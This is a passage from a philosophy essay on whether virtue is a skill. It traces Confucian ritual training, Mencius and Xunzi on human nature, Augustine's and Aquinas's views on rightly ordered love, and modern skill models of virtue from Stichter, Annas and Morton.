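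This training involves more than moving correctly. Confucius points out that people also feed their dogs and horses, so feeding one's parents isn't enough to show them respect. In treating parents, he says, "it is the expression on the face that is difficult" (2.8). A son may do all the heavy chores and let his parents eat first, but with a sour look. To keep up a pleasant expression for years, he has to change how he feels about his parents, because he can't do it just by controlling his face.

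Confucian mourning rules called for a man to withdraw from public life for three years after a parent's death (in practice twenty-seven months) and give up music, fine food and comfort. The disciple Zai Wo thought one year was enough (Analects 17.21). Confucius asked whether he would feel comfortable eating rice and wearing brocade after a year. Zai Wo said he would, and Confucius told him to go ahead. But after Zai Wo left, Confucius told the others that he was not humane, since every child spends three years in its parents' arms.

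Confucius's answer to Zai Wo suggests that mourning rules express a grief the son already feels, and that there is little point in imposing them on someone who doesn't feel it. This makes it hard to see how ritual could *train* feeling, but it probably does so by first directing attention. A mourner without music, guests or work has little to think about except the dead, and may remember kindnesses he had forgotten. Likewise, a child who has to say "thank you" for a present looks at the present and at the aunt who brought it, and over the years starts to feel some gratitude. This doesn't always work, and Zai Wo might have spent the extra two years thinking about other things.

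Earlier Chinese writers often explained sacrifices as gifts to the spirits in return for benefits. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confucius*, Confucius's innovation was to stress the performer's state of mind, above all reverence. Reverence includes paying attention. When Confucius visited the Grand Temple, he asked about every detail, and someone sneered that this supposed expert knew nothing about ritual. Confucius replied that asking *was* ritual (*Analects* 3.15). Similarly, a surgeon who is sure which knee she is operating on may still ask the nurse to confirm it.

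Archery trained character too. Confucius says that gentlemen compete only in archery, where they bow and give way to each other before shooting and drink together afterwards. Mencius adds that an archer who misses doesn't resent the person who beat him, but looks for the fault in himself (2A7). This attitude is useful well beyond archery. Skill alone doesn't produce it, since many excellent sportsmen are bad losers, so the bowing presumably helps to teach it.

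People who have mastered ritual can also depart from its rules. The rules called for a hemp cap, but Confucius wore silk as others did, because it was cheaper. They also required him to bow before climbing the steps to his ruler, and he kept doing so because he thought the new custom of bowing at the top was arrogant (9.3). Slingerland concludes that someone who grasps the meaning of a rite can judge which changes would preserve that meaning, though he admits that the change of cap was minor and that Confucius only went along with it. Confucius also says that a man who can recite three hundred poems but can't use his own initiative on a diplomatic mission has gained nothing from them (13.5). Ryle's chess opponent, who knew every maxim and still played stupidly, had the same problem.

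Confucius thinks a person can have too much refinement. He says that someone with more refinement than plain substance is a clerk, though someone with more substance than refinement is a bumpkin (6.18). If he must choose, he prefers feeling, and he says that at a funeral it is better to be guided by grief than to attend only to the rules (3.4).

### Why joy ranks above knowledge

Confucius says that loving something is better than knowing it, and that taking joy in it is better still (6.20). Eno notes that Confucius could mean any activity, but probably means the *dao*, or right way to live. A man who merely knows that he should visit his sick mother may not go. One who loves doing right will want to go, but may still feel the journey as a sacrifice. One who takes joy in doing right will be glad to go.

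The remark also seems true of ordinary skills. A pianist who enjoys practising will practise more than one who only wants to play well, and will hear things that a bored pianist misses. Ran Qiu once told Confucius that he delighted in his way but wasn't strong enough to follow it. Confucius replied that people without enough strength collapse halfway, and that Ran Qiu was drawing a line for himself (6.12). He evidently doubted that anyone who really delighted in the way would stop so early. His favourite disciple, Yan Hui, kept his joy while living in a shabby lane on a bowl of food and a dipper of drink.

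But joy can't be enough by itself, since the mercenary surgeon may enjoy his work enormously. Confucius separates delights that improve people, such as ritual, music and praising others, from delights that harm them, such as arrogance and idle wandering (16.5). Aristotle agrees with Confucius that good people enjoy acting well and that we have to be taught what to enjoy.

### Mencius on tending what is already there

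Mencius thought everyone starts with the beginnings of virtue. He says that anyone who suddenly saw a small child about to fall into a well would feel alarm and pity (2A6). They would not feel this to win favour with the child's parents or praise from their neighbours, or because they disliked the sound of crying, since they would have no time to think of such things. Mencius calls pity the beginning of humaneness, shame the beginning of rightness, deference the beginning of ritual, and the sense of right and wrong the beginning of wisdom. He says people have all four just as they have four limbs.

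The example is persuasive, but it shows only that nearly everyone would feel a pang. Someone might feel it and still walk on, and Mencius doesn't say that everyone would run to the well. He therefore has to explain how people get from that pang to steady humane conduct. Elsewhere, he reminds King Xuan of Qi that the king once spared an ox on its way to slaughter because he could not bear its distress (1A7). Mencius asks why the king's kindness reaches an ox but not his own people.

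The king asks Mencius how being unwilling differs from being unable. Mencius answers that a man who says he can't carry Mount Tai across the sea is telling the truth, while one who says he can't help an old man crack his stiff joints is simply unwilling. He thinks the king is unwilling. The half-hearted surgeon is unwilling too. But the king spared an ox and had his servants kill a sheep in its place, because he had seen the ox and not the sheep. If he pities only what he can see, he may need a good deal of practice before he feels for farmers in a distant province.

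Mencius warns against hurrying this process. A farmer in the state of Song worried that his seedlings weren't growing, so he pulled each of them up a little (2A2). He came home exhausted and told his family he had been helping the plants grow. His son ran out to look and found them withered. Parents make this mistake when they force a small child to give away her favourite toy and smile about it, since she may learn only to hide what she feels. But Mencius also criticises people who never weed their fields, so he doesn't think the beginnings will grow without any care.

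### Xunzi on remaking what is there

Xunzi, a Confucian of the third century BC, argued against Mencius that human nature is bad. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his word for "bad" is closer to "detestable" than to "evil" in Augustine's sense. He meant that people are born wanting profit and prone to envy, and would fight if they followed these tendencies. He thought they need ritual and teachers, just as crooked wood needs steaming and pressing to become straight.

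Becoming good takes long, deliberate effort. Xunzi says that a carver who gives up can't cut even rotten wood, while one who keeps going can engrave metal. But effort without guidance could make someone worse. Sarkissian explains that a student needs to know both general models of conduct and how to apply them in his own life, and that he needs a teacher especially for the second. A son may know that he must respect his father and still be unsure what respect requires when his father is losing his sight but wants to drive the family to a wedding. Eventually a good student can correct himself without a teacher. Xunzi says that anyone in the street could become a sage like the legendary king Yu.

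In "Encouraging Learning", the first chapter of his book, Xunzi sets a very high standard. An archer who misses once in a hundred shots is not yet good at archery, and a driver who stops half a step short of a thousand *li* (more than three hundred miles) is not yet good at driving. Likewise, someone who doesn't fully understand how different kinds of things are related, or who is not single-minded about humaneness and rightness, is not yet good at learning.

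Xunzi's standard, by which a single miss disqualifies an archer, is too strict for archery. The best archers sometimes miss, and by the same standard no surgeon who ever made a mistake would be good at surgery. The standard makes more sense for moral learning, which Xunzi says ordinary people are in one moment and out of the next. A shopkeeper who gives honest change to ninety-nine customers and cheats the hundredth, who is blind, is not almost perfectly honest, because he may have been waiting for someone who couldn't check.

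But the two failures differ, because the archer was trying to hit the target and the shopkeeper wasn't trying to be honest. More practice might help the archer, but it could make the shopkeeper better at cheating. Xunzi can reply that single-mindedness is part of what one practises in his kind of learning. As he uses the phrase, "good at learning" already includes caring about the right things, so it is more like "good doctor" than "good at surgery".

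Xunzi also has to explain how the first sages became good without teachers. He answers that they created ritual through accumulated effort, just as potters make pots, which are no part of their nature. But potters already wanted pots, whereas people with only selfish desires might want ritual to stop the fighting, but would mainly want everyone *else* to follow it. Mencius has an easier answer, since his sages could start from pity, but he has to explain why so many people who begin with the same feelings turn out badly.

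Mencius and Xunzi agree that anyone can become good and that few people do, but they would bring up a child differently. When Ruth cries over sharing her cherries, Mencius would try to draw out the sympathy she already has for her cousin. Xunzi would rely more on her father's instructions and a lot of repetition, though most parents combine the two approaches.

Xunzi's view can be reconciled with Aristotle's claim that nothing can form a habit contrary to its nature, because by "nature" Xunzi means what people have without effort, and he thinks they also have the materials for learning. In this respect they are like wood, which a carpenter can bend by steaming it, and unlike Aristotle's example of a stone, which can never be trained to rise. Mencius departs further from Aristotle. He thinks everyone has the same beginnings, which already lead towards full virtue, whereas Aristotle observes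 that some children are born bold and others gentle.

### Whether skills are part of virtue

Stalnaker (2010), in *Virtue as Mastery in Early Confucianism*, uses these texts to question the sharp distinction that philosophers from Aristotle to Alasdair MacIntyre have drawn between skills and virtues. He accepts the distinction up to a point, but argues that some virtues are "partially constituted by the mastery of certain skills". This is a stronger claim than saying that skills are useful to good people. A car helps a generous woman visit lonely neighbours, but it isn't part of her generosity. Knowing how to conduct oneself at a funeral, however, is part of ritual propriety, so nobody can have that virtue without it.

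If Stalnaker is right, the *Analects* passages against mere ability don't conflict with those about training, because skill can be part of a virtue without being the whole of it. A kind foreigner who laughs nervously at a funeral lacks the manners, while the village worthy has them but lacks concern for others.

His other case is Mencius's account of moral discernment. Mencius says that everyone enjoys the dishes of the great cook Yi Ya, and that the human heart likewise delights in what is right, which the sages discovered first (6A7). As Sarkissian reports, Eric Hutton takes the sages to be connoisseurs with a trained taste for what pleases the heart. Dobin Choi thinks they are more like the cook, because people delight in what the sages do. Choi's reading fits the comparison better, since Yi Ya is famous for his cooking.

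On either reading, approval seems to be evidence of expertise, which is a problem for Mencius because everyone also approves of the village worthy. As Sarkissian remarks, a cicada catcher can prove his skill by showing his catch, but a moral expert has nothing so definite to show. Confucius offers a partial answer when he says it is better for the good people in a village to like a man and the bad to dislike him than for everyone to like him (13.24), but this helps only someone who already knows which villagers are good.

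Kim (2021), in *Skill, Practice, and Virtue*, raises questions and objections about the tight connection Stalnaker finds between skill and virtue. There are good reasons to wonder how tight it can be. Suppose a courteous old man has a stroke and can no longer bow, speak clearly or control his face. If his courtesy partly consisted in these abilities, he seems to have lost part of a virtue through bad luck. Stalnaker could answer that the man still knows what courtesy requires and shows it however he can, perhaps by squeezing a visitor's hand. But then the virtue consists less in the trained performance than in the judgement and concern behind it.

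It is also unclear which virtues the thesis covers. It is very plausible for ritual propriety, because the Confucians defined this virtue partly by ceremonies that take skill. Honesty requires much less skill. A blunt man who always tells the truth may do so clumsily, but it would be odd to call him only partly honest.

Another difficulty is that skill at ritual depends on a particular culture. The Mohists, early rivals of the Confucians, denied that a custom is right because people have always followed it, and wanted an independent standard, like a carpenter's square. When someone asked Confucius how he would put up with the crudeness of foreign tribes, he replied that there would be no crudeness once a gentleman lived among them (9.14). This sounds complacent. Among foreigners he would do better to ask about everything, as he did in the Grand Temple, and that habit might be the part of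 his training that would carry over best to another culture.

### How far the Confucians are from Aristotle

Confucius and Aristotle differ less than they first seem to. Confucius tells Zilu that people who love courage but not learning cause chaos, and that people who love keeping their word but not learning harm others (17.8). Aristotle similarly thinks that natural virtue without wisdom can do harm. Confucius also says that a humane man will be brave, although a brave man may not be humane (14.4). Aristotle accepts the first claim, but he would have to call the courage of a brave man who isn't humane incomplete, since he thinks nobody can fully have one virtue without the others.

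The size of the remaining gap depends partly on how one reads Aristotle. In *Virtue, Skill, and Mastery*, a chapter of a later book, Stalnaker sides against MacIntyre and with Julia Annas and Daniel Russell, who emphasise how much Aristotle's virtues resemble skills. Aristotle says that the magnificent man is like an artist, because he can see what is fitting and spend large sums with taste. On this virtue, at least, Aristotle comes close to Stalnaker's view.

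Confucians care more than Aristotle does about the manner in which a good act is done. Aristotle's generous man gives the right amount to the right person at the right time, and does it gladly. A Confucian would also notice whether he offered the gift with both hands, waited for his guest to sit down, and spared a poor friend the embarrassment of thanking him in front of others. People can practise these things, and someone who gets them wrong may hurt the friend he meant to help.

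## Augustine and Aquinas on ability without rightly directed love

Augustine of Hippo (354–430), a Christian bishop in Roman North Africa, thought that what people love decides whether their ability and discipline amount to virtue. On his view, a host who offers a gift with both hands and spares a poor friend embarrassment still lacks virtue if he does so to win the other guests' admiration. Mencius had a similar complaint about the village worthy, but Augustine applied his own to the heroes of Rome and to everyone else who does not love God.

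### Goods that people can misuse

Augustine's *De libero arbitrio* (*On Free Choice of the Will*) is a dialogue about whether God should have given us free will, since we sin by it. His companion Evodius suggests that God should have made the will like justice, which nobody can use wrongly. Augustine replies that we don't judge God's other gifts this way. People use their hands for cruelty and their eyes to feed their lust, yet a body without hands or eyes lacks something good. We blame the people who misuse these gifts rather than God for giving them.

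Augustine then ranks goods by whether we can live rightly without them and whether we can misuse them. Bodily goods are the least, since a one-eyed man can live rightly. Powers of the soul, such as free will, are middle goods, because we can't live rightly without them but can misuse them. Virtues are great goods, and nobody can misuse them, because "the work of virtue is the good use" of things we could also use badly.

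Skill doesn't fit neatly into this ranking. Surgical skill belongs to the soul, but people can live rightly without it, as they can without beauty. A surgeon can also misuse it, which Aristotle had explained by calling skill a two-way power. In Augustine's terms, the surgeon needs something further to use the skill well.

Augustine's claim that nobody can use virtue badly may seem too easy, since he defines virtue as good use. Suppose a kind doctor covers up a colleague's mistake, and the colleague later kills a patient. Augustine can answer that the doctor misused a kind feeling, and that the virtue of kindness would have included right reason, which he says rules in every virtue. This answer is consistent, but it means that neither warm feelings nor steady habits are enough to show that someone has a virtue.

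In the *Euthydemus*, Socrates also looked for something that would ensure the right use of everything else, and decided it was knowledge. Augustine looks to the will instead. Evodius asks how the will, which uses other things, can itself be something we use. Augustine answers that the will can use itself, just as reason knows itself as well as other things and memory remembers that we have a memory. The will uses itself well when it clings to the unchangeable good, which is God. It sins when it turns away from God towards a private good, as when people want to be their own masters, pry into other people's affairs or love bodily pleasure. The evil lies in turning away, not in the will itself or the things it wants.

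Augustine calls a good private if people can't fully share it. He remarks that even if a singer could sing forever, her admirers would fight for the seats near her, whereas people can grasp a truth without leaving less of it for others. The mercenary surgeon's fee is a private good because his patients no longer have the money. If he wanted to know why a wound wasn't healing, every surgeon in the hospital could learn the answer with him.

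### Virtue as the order of love

In *City of God*, Augustine says that when a miser prefers his gold to justice, the fault is in the man and not in the gold. He holds that every created thing is good and that we can love it well or badly. He therefore briefly defines virtue as "the order of love". Philosophers now call this ordered love, which means loving each thing in the degree and for the end it deserves.

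Augustine describes the traditional virtues as kinds of love in *On the Morals of the Catholic Church*. Temperance is love that gives itself entirely to what it loves, and fortitude is love that readily bears everything for its sake. These descriptions would also fit a gambler who gives himself entirely to roulette and readily bears hunger and divorce for it. Augustine excludes the gambler by defining virtue as perfect love of God.

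Ordered love explains what is wrong with the mercenary surgeon without implying that it is wrong to want money. He puts his fee above his patients' health. The half-hearted surgeon may love his rest, which is also a good thing, more than the people who depend on him. Even a better love can be out of order. Suppose a surgeon alters hospital records to hide his daughter's negligence. Some people would say that he loves her too much, and others that he loves justice too little. For Augustine, both describe the same fault, which is that he puts her above justice.

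However, having one's loves in the right order isn't enough to know what to do in a particular case. A surgeon with a feverish child at home and a patient who may start to bleed can love both as she should and still not know whether to go home. She needs practical wisdom to decide.

### The miser's four virtues

Augustine's fullest argument comes from a quarrel with Julian, an Italian bishop who followed Pelagius. The Pelagians believed that people can live rightly by their own free will, while Augustine thought they need God's grace, or unearned help. Julian pointed to pagans who were merciful, chaste and sober without Christian faith. Augustine's *Against Julian* (1957 translation) quotes him as holding that prudence, justice, temperance and fortitude remain the same qualities whether people direct them to eternal or temporal things, and that a person's aims affect only what reward the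 virtues deserve.

Augustine replies that misers would then have all four virtues. A miser is prudent in working out how to make a profit. He seems just, because he leaves other people's property alone and even writes off some of his own losses, but he does this to avoid losing more in a lawsuit. He lives temperately because luxury is expensive. He has the fortitude to cross oceans to escape poverty. Augustine reports that during the barbarian invasions some misers refused to reveal their possessions even under torture. Catiline, who conspired against the Roman republic, would qualify too, because he shared what he had with his friends and could endure extreme cold and hunger.

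Augustine concludes that we must tell virtues from vices by their ends and not by their functions. The function is what someone does, and the end is what they do it for. Some vices are easy to recognise, such as rashness, which is plainly the opposite of prudence. Others look like virtues. Stubbornness resembles constancy, and cleverness, which Aristotle did not count as a vice in itself, resembles prudence.

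The example of the miser refutes Julian's claim that aims make no difference to what a virtue is. Julian might have replied that the miser isn't just even in his conduct, since he would steal if he could do so safely, but this reply helps Augustine because it explains the miser's unreliability by what he wants. An honest man and a miser may both return a lost purse while its owner is watching, and we have to know why each man returned it to predict what he would do if no one were watching.

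Julian raised a harder case, that of a pagan who clothes a naked man, binds up a stranger's wounds, or refuses to give false evidence even under torture. He asked whether these acts are sins because they don't come from faith. Augustine answered that clothing the naked is not a sin in itself, but that the pagan sins in doing it because he doesn't do it to glorify God. He compared a will without faith to a bad tree, which can't bear good fruit. Julian joked that by this reasoning the crops in pagans' fields are not real crops. Augustine replied that God makes the crops, while the pagans are responsible for their own wills.

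This reply answers the joke but not the objection. The miser wants something that isn't worth what he gives up for it, whereas the pagan wants a shivering stranger to be warm, which is worth wanting, and if nobody is watching he may have no further motive. Augustine also points out that mercy can be wrong, as when a judge favours a man for being poor, but this shows only that mercy needs good judgement. To show that the pagan's mercy is sinful, Augustine has to add that people must direct every good act to God, and the example of the miser doesn't support that claim.

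### What the love of glory did for Rome

In the fifth book of *City of God*, Augustine asks why God allowed the Romans to win so great an empire. He accepts the historian Sallust's description of the early Romans as "greedy of praise, prodigal of wealth". They loved glory so much that it suppressed all their other passions. His many examples include Cincinnatus, who farmed four acres, left his plough to become dictator, won his war and went back to being poor. Fabricius turned down a quarter of King Pyrrhus's kingdom. Regulus kept his oath to return to his Carthaginian captors, who tortured him to death.

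Augustine does not suggest that these men were pretending. He admires them enough to use them to shame Christians, who ought to do at least as much for heaven. He also thinks their restraint improved their abilities, saying that the Romans practised the arts of ruling and conquering "with the more skill" the less they gave themselves up to pleasure and money-making. A faulty love can therefore make people better at what they do. A surgeon who lives for her reputation may practise harder and drink less than a contented colleague, and get better results.

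Augustine still considers the love of praise a vice, although it restrains worse ones, and he calls people who control themselves for its sake "only less base". It could also do harm. Sallust had praised Julius Caesar for wanting a new war in which he could show his talents, and Augustine remarks that heroes of this kind prayed for wretched nations to be stirred into fighting. Marcus Pulvillus was dedicating a temple when his rivals brought him false news of his son's death, hoping that he would leave and let a colleague finish. He told them to throw the body out unburied and carried on. Love of praise may also lead the ambitious surgeon to prefer rare operations to useful ones, and to turn away dying patients who would lower her success rate.

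Augustine thinks some kinds of ambition are worse than others. He observes that people who want good judges to think well of them have a reason not to commit crimes, though they may fake the virtue they lack. Those who want only power have no such reason, and he names Nero as the extreme case. Cato is at the other extreme. Sallust wrote that the less Cato sought glory, the more it followed him. Augustine thinks Cato came nearer to true virtue than Caesar did, because it is better to be content with the judgement of one's own conscience.

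Augustine discusses a picture that some philosophers described to mock the followers of Epicurus, who valued virtue for the sake of pleasure. In it, Pleasure sits on a throne and the virtues wait on her as slaves. Prudence looks out for dangers to her, and Temperance stops her from eating so much that she falls ill. Augustine agrees that the picture is disgusting, but says it would be little better with Glory on the throne. He adds that a man who despises other people's praise but is pleased with himself is still trying to please a man, namely himself.

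Augustine draws the general conclusion in the nineteenth book, in a chapter headed *That Where There is No True Religion There are No True Virtues*. Virtues that people don't refer to God are "rather vices than virtues", even when people want them for their own sake, because they are then swollen with pride. This directly challenges Aristotle's requirement that virtuous people choose good acts for their own sake. His objection works against someone who helps a friend in order to admire his own generosity. But the woman who pays her friend's rent may not be thinking about herself at all, and it is hard to see why her act would involve pride.

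### Whether Augustine said "splendid vices"

Augustine never called the virtues of pagans "splendid vices", though people often use the phrase to sum up his view. The phrase is close to his verdict in the nineteenth book, but it leaves out much of what he says elsewhere. He says that people outside the city of God are more useful to the earthly city if they have even this lesser virtue than if they don't. He also calls the few men who made Rome great "good in their own way". In *Against Julian*, he says that God will punish Fabricius less than Catiline.

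Terence Irwin has defended a milder reading of Augustine, on which pagans fall short of true virtue but still have real merits. The remarks about usefulness support him. The remark about Fabricius is less helpful, because Augustine immediately explains that Fabricius was not good, only less wicked, since he "did not deviate so much from the true virtues". Augustine allows for degrees, but in this passage they are degrees of distance from virtue, and a person can be closer to virtue than others without having it.

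Augustine is more generous to Christians than to pagans. He says that the desire for glory keeps tempting even people who are making good progress in virtue, and that what matters is whether their love of righteousness is stronger. He also values the "feeble beginnings" of virtue in the saints above the most famous virtue of the pagans. So a Christian with mixed motives can have the beginnings of true virtue, while a pagan with the same motives does not have even those. Augustine's reason is presumably that the Christian is moving toward the right end, however slowly. This is fair if the pagan is seeking glory, but much less convincing if he simply wants to help someone.

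Jennifer Herdt's *Putting on Virtue* (2008) traces how this suspicion affected later Christian thought. If good conduct from an imperfect motive is only vice in disguise, then anyone who acts well before they love rightly looks like a hypocrite, which would be a serious problem for habituation. Aristotle can treat Ruth's early, imperfect motives for sharing her cherries as steps towards generosity, but a strict follower of Augustine has to explain why she is not just practising obedience and self-indulgence.

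### Aquinas on skill and its use

Thomas Aquinas (c. 1225–1274), an Italian friar and theologian, tried to accommodate both Augustine and Aristotle. In his main work, the *Summa Theologiae*, he says that a settled disposition can be called a virtue because it makes a person able to do good work, or because it also makes the person use that ability rightly. Only dispositions of the part of us that desires and chooses do the second, because desire sets our other abilities to work.

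Skill is therefore a virtue only in the weaker sense. We praise craftsmen for the quality of their work, which doesn't depend on what they want or how they feel, just as a geometer's proof is equally good whether he is cheerful or angry. To use a skill well, a craftsman also needs a good will, which comes from virtues such as justice. Aquinas can say that the mercenary surgeon is fully skilled but lacks justice, without treating his skill as a disguised vice, the way Augustine treated the miser's prudence.

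By Aquinas's time, theologians had a standard definition of virtue drawn from Augustine's writings. It called virtue a good quality of the mind, by which we live rightly, which nobody uses badly, and which God alone works in us. The last clause seems to rule out Aristotle's view that people become just by practice. Aquinas argues in *On the Virtues in General* that the rest of the definition fits both acquired virtues and those that God gives. Budziszewski notes in *Commentary on Thomas Aquinas's Virtue Ethics* that one slight change would make the whole definition cover both. In the *Summa Th. I-II*, Aquinas also reinterprets the phrase "order of love" as referring to what virtue is for, since virtue sets our love in order. This reading allows for Ruth, whose loves are not yet in order when she starts to practise.

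Aquinas treats prudence, his name for practical wisdom, in the same way. We call someone a "good robber" if he plans his robberies well, but he has only false prudence, because his end is bad. A good sailor or businessman plans well for a worthwhile end, but that end belongs to his occupation, not to life as a whole, so his prudence is real but imperfect. Someone who judges well about life as a whole but fails to act on that judgment also has imperfect prudence. The mercenary surgeon shows the sailor's imperfect prudence when he plans a difficult operation and the robber's false prudence when he chooses whom to cheat.

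Aquinas asks whether anyone can have true virtue without charity, by which he means the love of God above all things and of other people for God's sake. He agrees with Augustine that the miser's virtues are false, because the miser aims at something that only seems good. But if people aim at something really good, such as the safety of their country, their virtue is true, though imperfect unless they also direct it to God. Fabricius can therefore have true virtue. So can the pagan who clothes a naked man, because Aquinas holds that people without charity sin only when they act *from* their lack of it, for instance by clothing someone to promote their own unbelief, and not when they do good from natural kindness.

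Aquinas presents this as an explanation of what Augustine meant, and the translator of *Against Julian* recommends it to readers who find the book too harsh. The view is more believable, but it doesn't match the text. Augustine says that the pagan who clothes the man sins by failing to give glory to God in doing so, even if he has no bad purpose.

### How much depends on belief in God

Much of this argument doesn't depend on Christian belief. An atheist can agree that the miser's self-control is not temperance, that Pulvillus cared too much about his temple, and that the mercenary surgeon's planning is not wisdom. In each case, we can see what is wrong by comparing what the man wanted with what he would sacrifice for it. The general claim is that the same conduct can come from virtue or vice, depending on the end it serves. Aristotle said much the same about people who do just acts for the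 wrong reasons.

The verdict on Fabricius and the kind pagan is different, because it depends on the further beliefs that God is the highest good and that people must refer everything they do to him. Someone who doesn't share these beliefs has no reason to think that a surgeon who loves her patients but never thinks about God loves them in the wrong way. Even a Christian can follow Aquinas and call her virtue true but imperfect.

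However, Augustine's standard for ranking loves depends on his belief that God is the highest good and made everything else. An atheist needs another way to rank them. It is still easy to see without God that health matters more than a fee, but it is harder to say how a surgeon should rank her patients, her children, her country and the truth when they conflict, or whether there is a single right order.

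## The modern view that virtues are skills

Aquinas called skill a virtue only in a weak sense. In recent decades, some philosophers have returned to the bolder idea of Socrates and the Stoics that virtue itself is a kind of skill. They draw on ancient texts and psychologists' research on experts, and they disagree about how closely virtue and skill are connected.

### Needing skills, resembling skills and being skills

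Matt Stichter, a leading defender of the skill model, sorts its versions by strength in *Virtue as a Skill*, a chapter with the same title as Annas's 1995 article. In the weakest version, virtues require skills but need not be skills themselves. Linda Zagzebski, who holds this version, thinks a virtue combines a characteristic motive with reliable success, and that skills supply the knowledge needed to succeed. For example, a generous man might use his skill with people to help his unemployed brother without humiliating him. For Zagzebski, the skill serves his generosity, but his generosity is not itself a skill.

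A stronger version is that virtues are *like* skills, because people acquire both in similar ways. Stichter attributes this version to Aristotle. The comparison is attractive because skills are easier to study than virtues. We can watch a pianist progress from copying her teacher to playing with understanding, but it is hard to watch someone become honest. The comparison also makes moral knowledge less mysterious. Paul Bloomfield argues that if knowing how to act well is one kind of practical knowledge, it belongs to a category that nobody finds suspect.

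The strongest version of this view is that virtues *are* skills, though of a special, moral kind. Stichter defends it and counts Annas as an ally. *The Importance of Roles in the Skill Analogy* accepts this reading of her 1995 article, but reads her book *Intelligent Virtue* (2011) as claiming only that virtue is like some skills.

The best defence of the strongest version is that many objections to it prove too little. James Wallace argued that virtues can't be skills because every virtue is worth having and many skills are not. Zagzebski replied that this shows only that some skills, such as picking pockets, are not virtues, which nobody denies. Stichter generalises her reply. Playing the violin is a skill even though most skills have nothing to do with music. So a difference between virtue and other skills counts against the model only if it doesn't come from virtue's concern with morality.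 For example, honesty would not be a skill if people were born honest or became honest by luck.

This rule is reasonable, but it lets the model's defenders accommodate many differences between virtue and skill. For example, Aristotle observed that a deliberate mistake counts against someone's virtue but not their skill, and a defender could say that this is just a peculiarity of moral skills. The more differences they explain this way, the less we learn by calling virtue a skill.

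### When good intentions are not enough

The most persuasive argument for the model is that well-meaning people who lack skill fail the people they want to help. Stichter's *The Role of Motivation and Wisdom in Virtues as Skills* retells Rosalind Hursthouse's example of a child drowning in a fast river. One man jumps in at once and swims after the child, but the current is too fast for him to catch up. A wiser rescuer runs along the bank until she is well ahead of the child, then jumps in. Both want to save the child just as much, so their motives can't explain the difference.

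One might object that the man only lacks knowledge of rivers, which is not a fault in his character. Hursthouse accepts that much of what a practically wise person knows is not moral knowledge, and that wicked people may know it too. Both a generous woman and a swindler have to notice what people need, though the swindler does so to exploit them. In this respect practical wisdom resembles what Aristotle called cleverness. But Stichter concedes that practical wisdom also includes judging which ends are worth pursuing, which he does not think is a skill.

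Other failures are harder to explain as ignorance of a subject like rivers. In *Moral Incompetence*, Morton imagines a professor who has to tell a graduate student that he has passed his exam but that the examiners don't think he is suited to research. She wants to be both honest and kind. She tells him directly, he is devastated, and he comes close to suicide before a colleague gets him help. Anyone could misjudge such a conversation once. But she keeps making this kind of mistake without noticing, because she is so sure of her good intentions that she pays little attention to the results. She could have asked colleagues how vulnerable the student was, or begun by asking him about his plans.

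Morton's other examples include a woman who stops competing for a promotion because she feels sorry for her rival, although she may have children to support and no other chance. Another is Cato, whom Augustine ranked above Caesar. Cato was brave and incorruptible, and he wanted to save the Roman Republic. He persuaded the Senate to refuse rewards for Pompey's soldiers, blocked efforts to win over the wealthy middle class, and denied Caesar a triumph. Each refusal may have been principled, but together they united the Senate's enemies against it. Morton thinks Cato helped destroy the Republic by choosing the wrong moments to stand on principle.

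Morton compares handling moral problems to riding a unicycle. Someone with good balance and coordination may still fall off, because riding requires combining these abilities in a particular way. Similarly, an intelligent person can be good at predicting events, understanding other people and applying principles, yet be unable to combine these abilities when two friends need incompatible things.

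Morton is undecided about whether moral competence is itself a virtue. We condemn a coward, but if a professor lacks moral competence, we would rather take her aside and suggest that she learn more about her effect on people. Moral competence also differs from courage, which is a mean between too little boldness and too much, because nobody can understand other people's reactions too well. But generosity includes knowing how to help people without making them feel small, and someone who stands up to a bully has to consider whether the bully will then turn on a weaker victim. These examples suggest that we can't neatly separate a virtue from the competence it needs.

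Morton's cases strongly support the claim that virtues need skills, which Zagzebski accepts, but they give weaker support to the claim that virtues *are* skills. The professor would become a better person if she learned tact, but she already has something that a tactful manipulator lacks, and anyone who holds that virtues are skills still has to explain what it is.

### Learning and aspiring

Annas thinks that virtue resembles only skills that combine "the need to learn and the drive to aspire". The need to learn means that people have to acquire the skill from others, by teaching or training. According to Dougherty, Annas divides the drive to aspire into drives to understand why one does things a certain way, to direct oneself, and to improve. People have to learn to tie shoelaces, but this skill doesn't involve the drive to aspire, because hardly anyone wants to keep getting better at it.

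For example, a boy's grandmother teaches him to take a cake to a sick neighbour every Sunday and stay for an hour. If he only copies her, he will do the same for everyone who falls ill. But if he wants to understand why they go, and realises that the neighbour is lonely and tires easily, he can decide for himself to bring a newspaper to a diabetic and leave after ten minutes. If he also wants to improve, he will notice that another neighbour hates being seen in bed, and telephone her instead.

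Understanding of this kind enables people to go beyond rules. Schuster counts Bloomfield among the philosophers who think that virtuous people judge what to do without simply following moral rules. Experts in other skills also know when to break the rules that beginners need. For example, a learner driver should never cross a solid white line, but an experienced driver crosses it to avoid a fallen cyclist. However, people also break rules for bad reasons. The mercenary surgeon ignores the rule about offering patients a second opinion, even though he knows exactly what it is for. So knowing when a rule defeats its own purpose is expertise only if the person cares about that purpose.

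Dougherty accepts that people need these drives to acquire a skill, but not that they need a drive to improve once they have it. The best builder in the world might no longer want to get better and still be the best. Annas would answer that if building doesn't require the drive, it isn't the sort of skill that resembles virtue. But she uses building as an example herself, along with tennis and the piano. Dougherty suspects that she treats the drive as a feature of the skills, when only people have drives. A skill can always be improved, but that doesn't mean everyone who has it must want to improve it.

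This objection seems right about skill but less clearly right about virtue, because someone who decides he is kind enough and need not think about it any more has probably become a little less kind. But if virtue requires a continuing wish to improve and no skill does, Annas has found a difference between them rather than a resemblance. Dougherty suggests she could make the point better by saying that we expect doctors to keep improving because they are doctors, and may expect people to keep becoming better because they are human beings.

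### Practising virtue

Stichter puts more weight on research about how experts train. With experience alone, most people reach an acceptable level and stay there, as drivers do. To improve further, they need what psychologists call deliberate practice, in which they work on something specific they can't yet do, get feedback, correct their mistakes and then set a new goal. People usually have to do much of this without a coach, so Stichter thinks they must learn to regulate themselves by setting their own goals and monitoring their own performance.

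Suppose a father loses his temper with his son every night at bedtime. He could decide that when the boy refuses to put on his pyjamas, he will wait a few seconds and lower his voice before answering, since just resolving to be more patient is too vague to help. He could then ask his wife how it went, and after a month start working on staying calm during the rush to get to school. With enough practice, he might answer calmly without thinking about it. Stichter cites research on fire commanders, who recognise a situation from earlier ones and act without comparing alternatives. They have to deliberate again when a situation is unfamiliar, so an expert also needs to notice when that happens.

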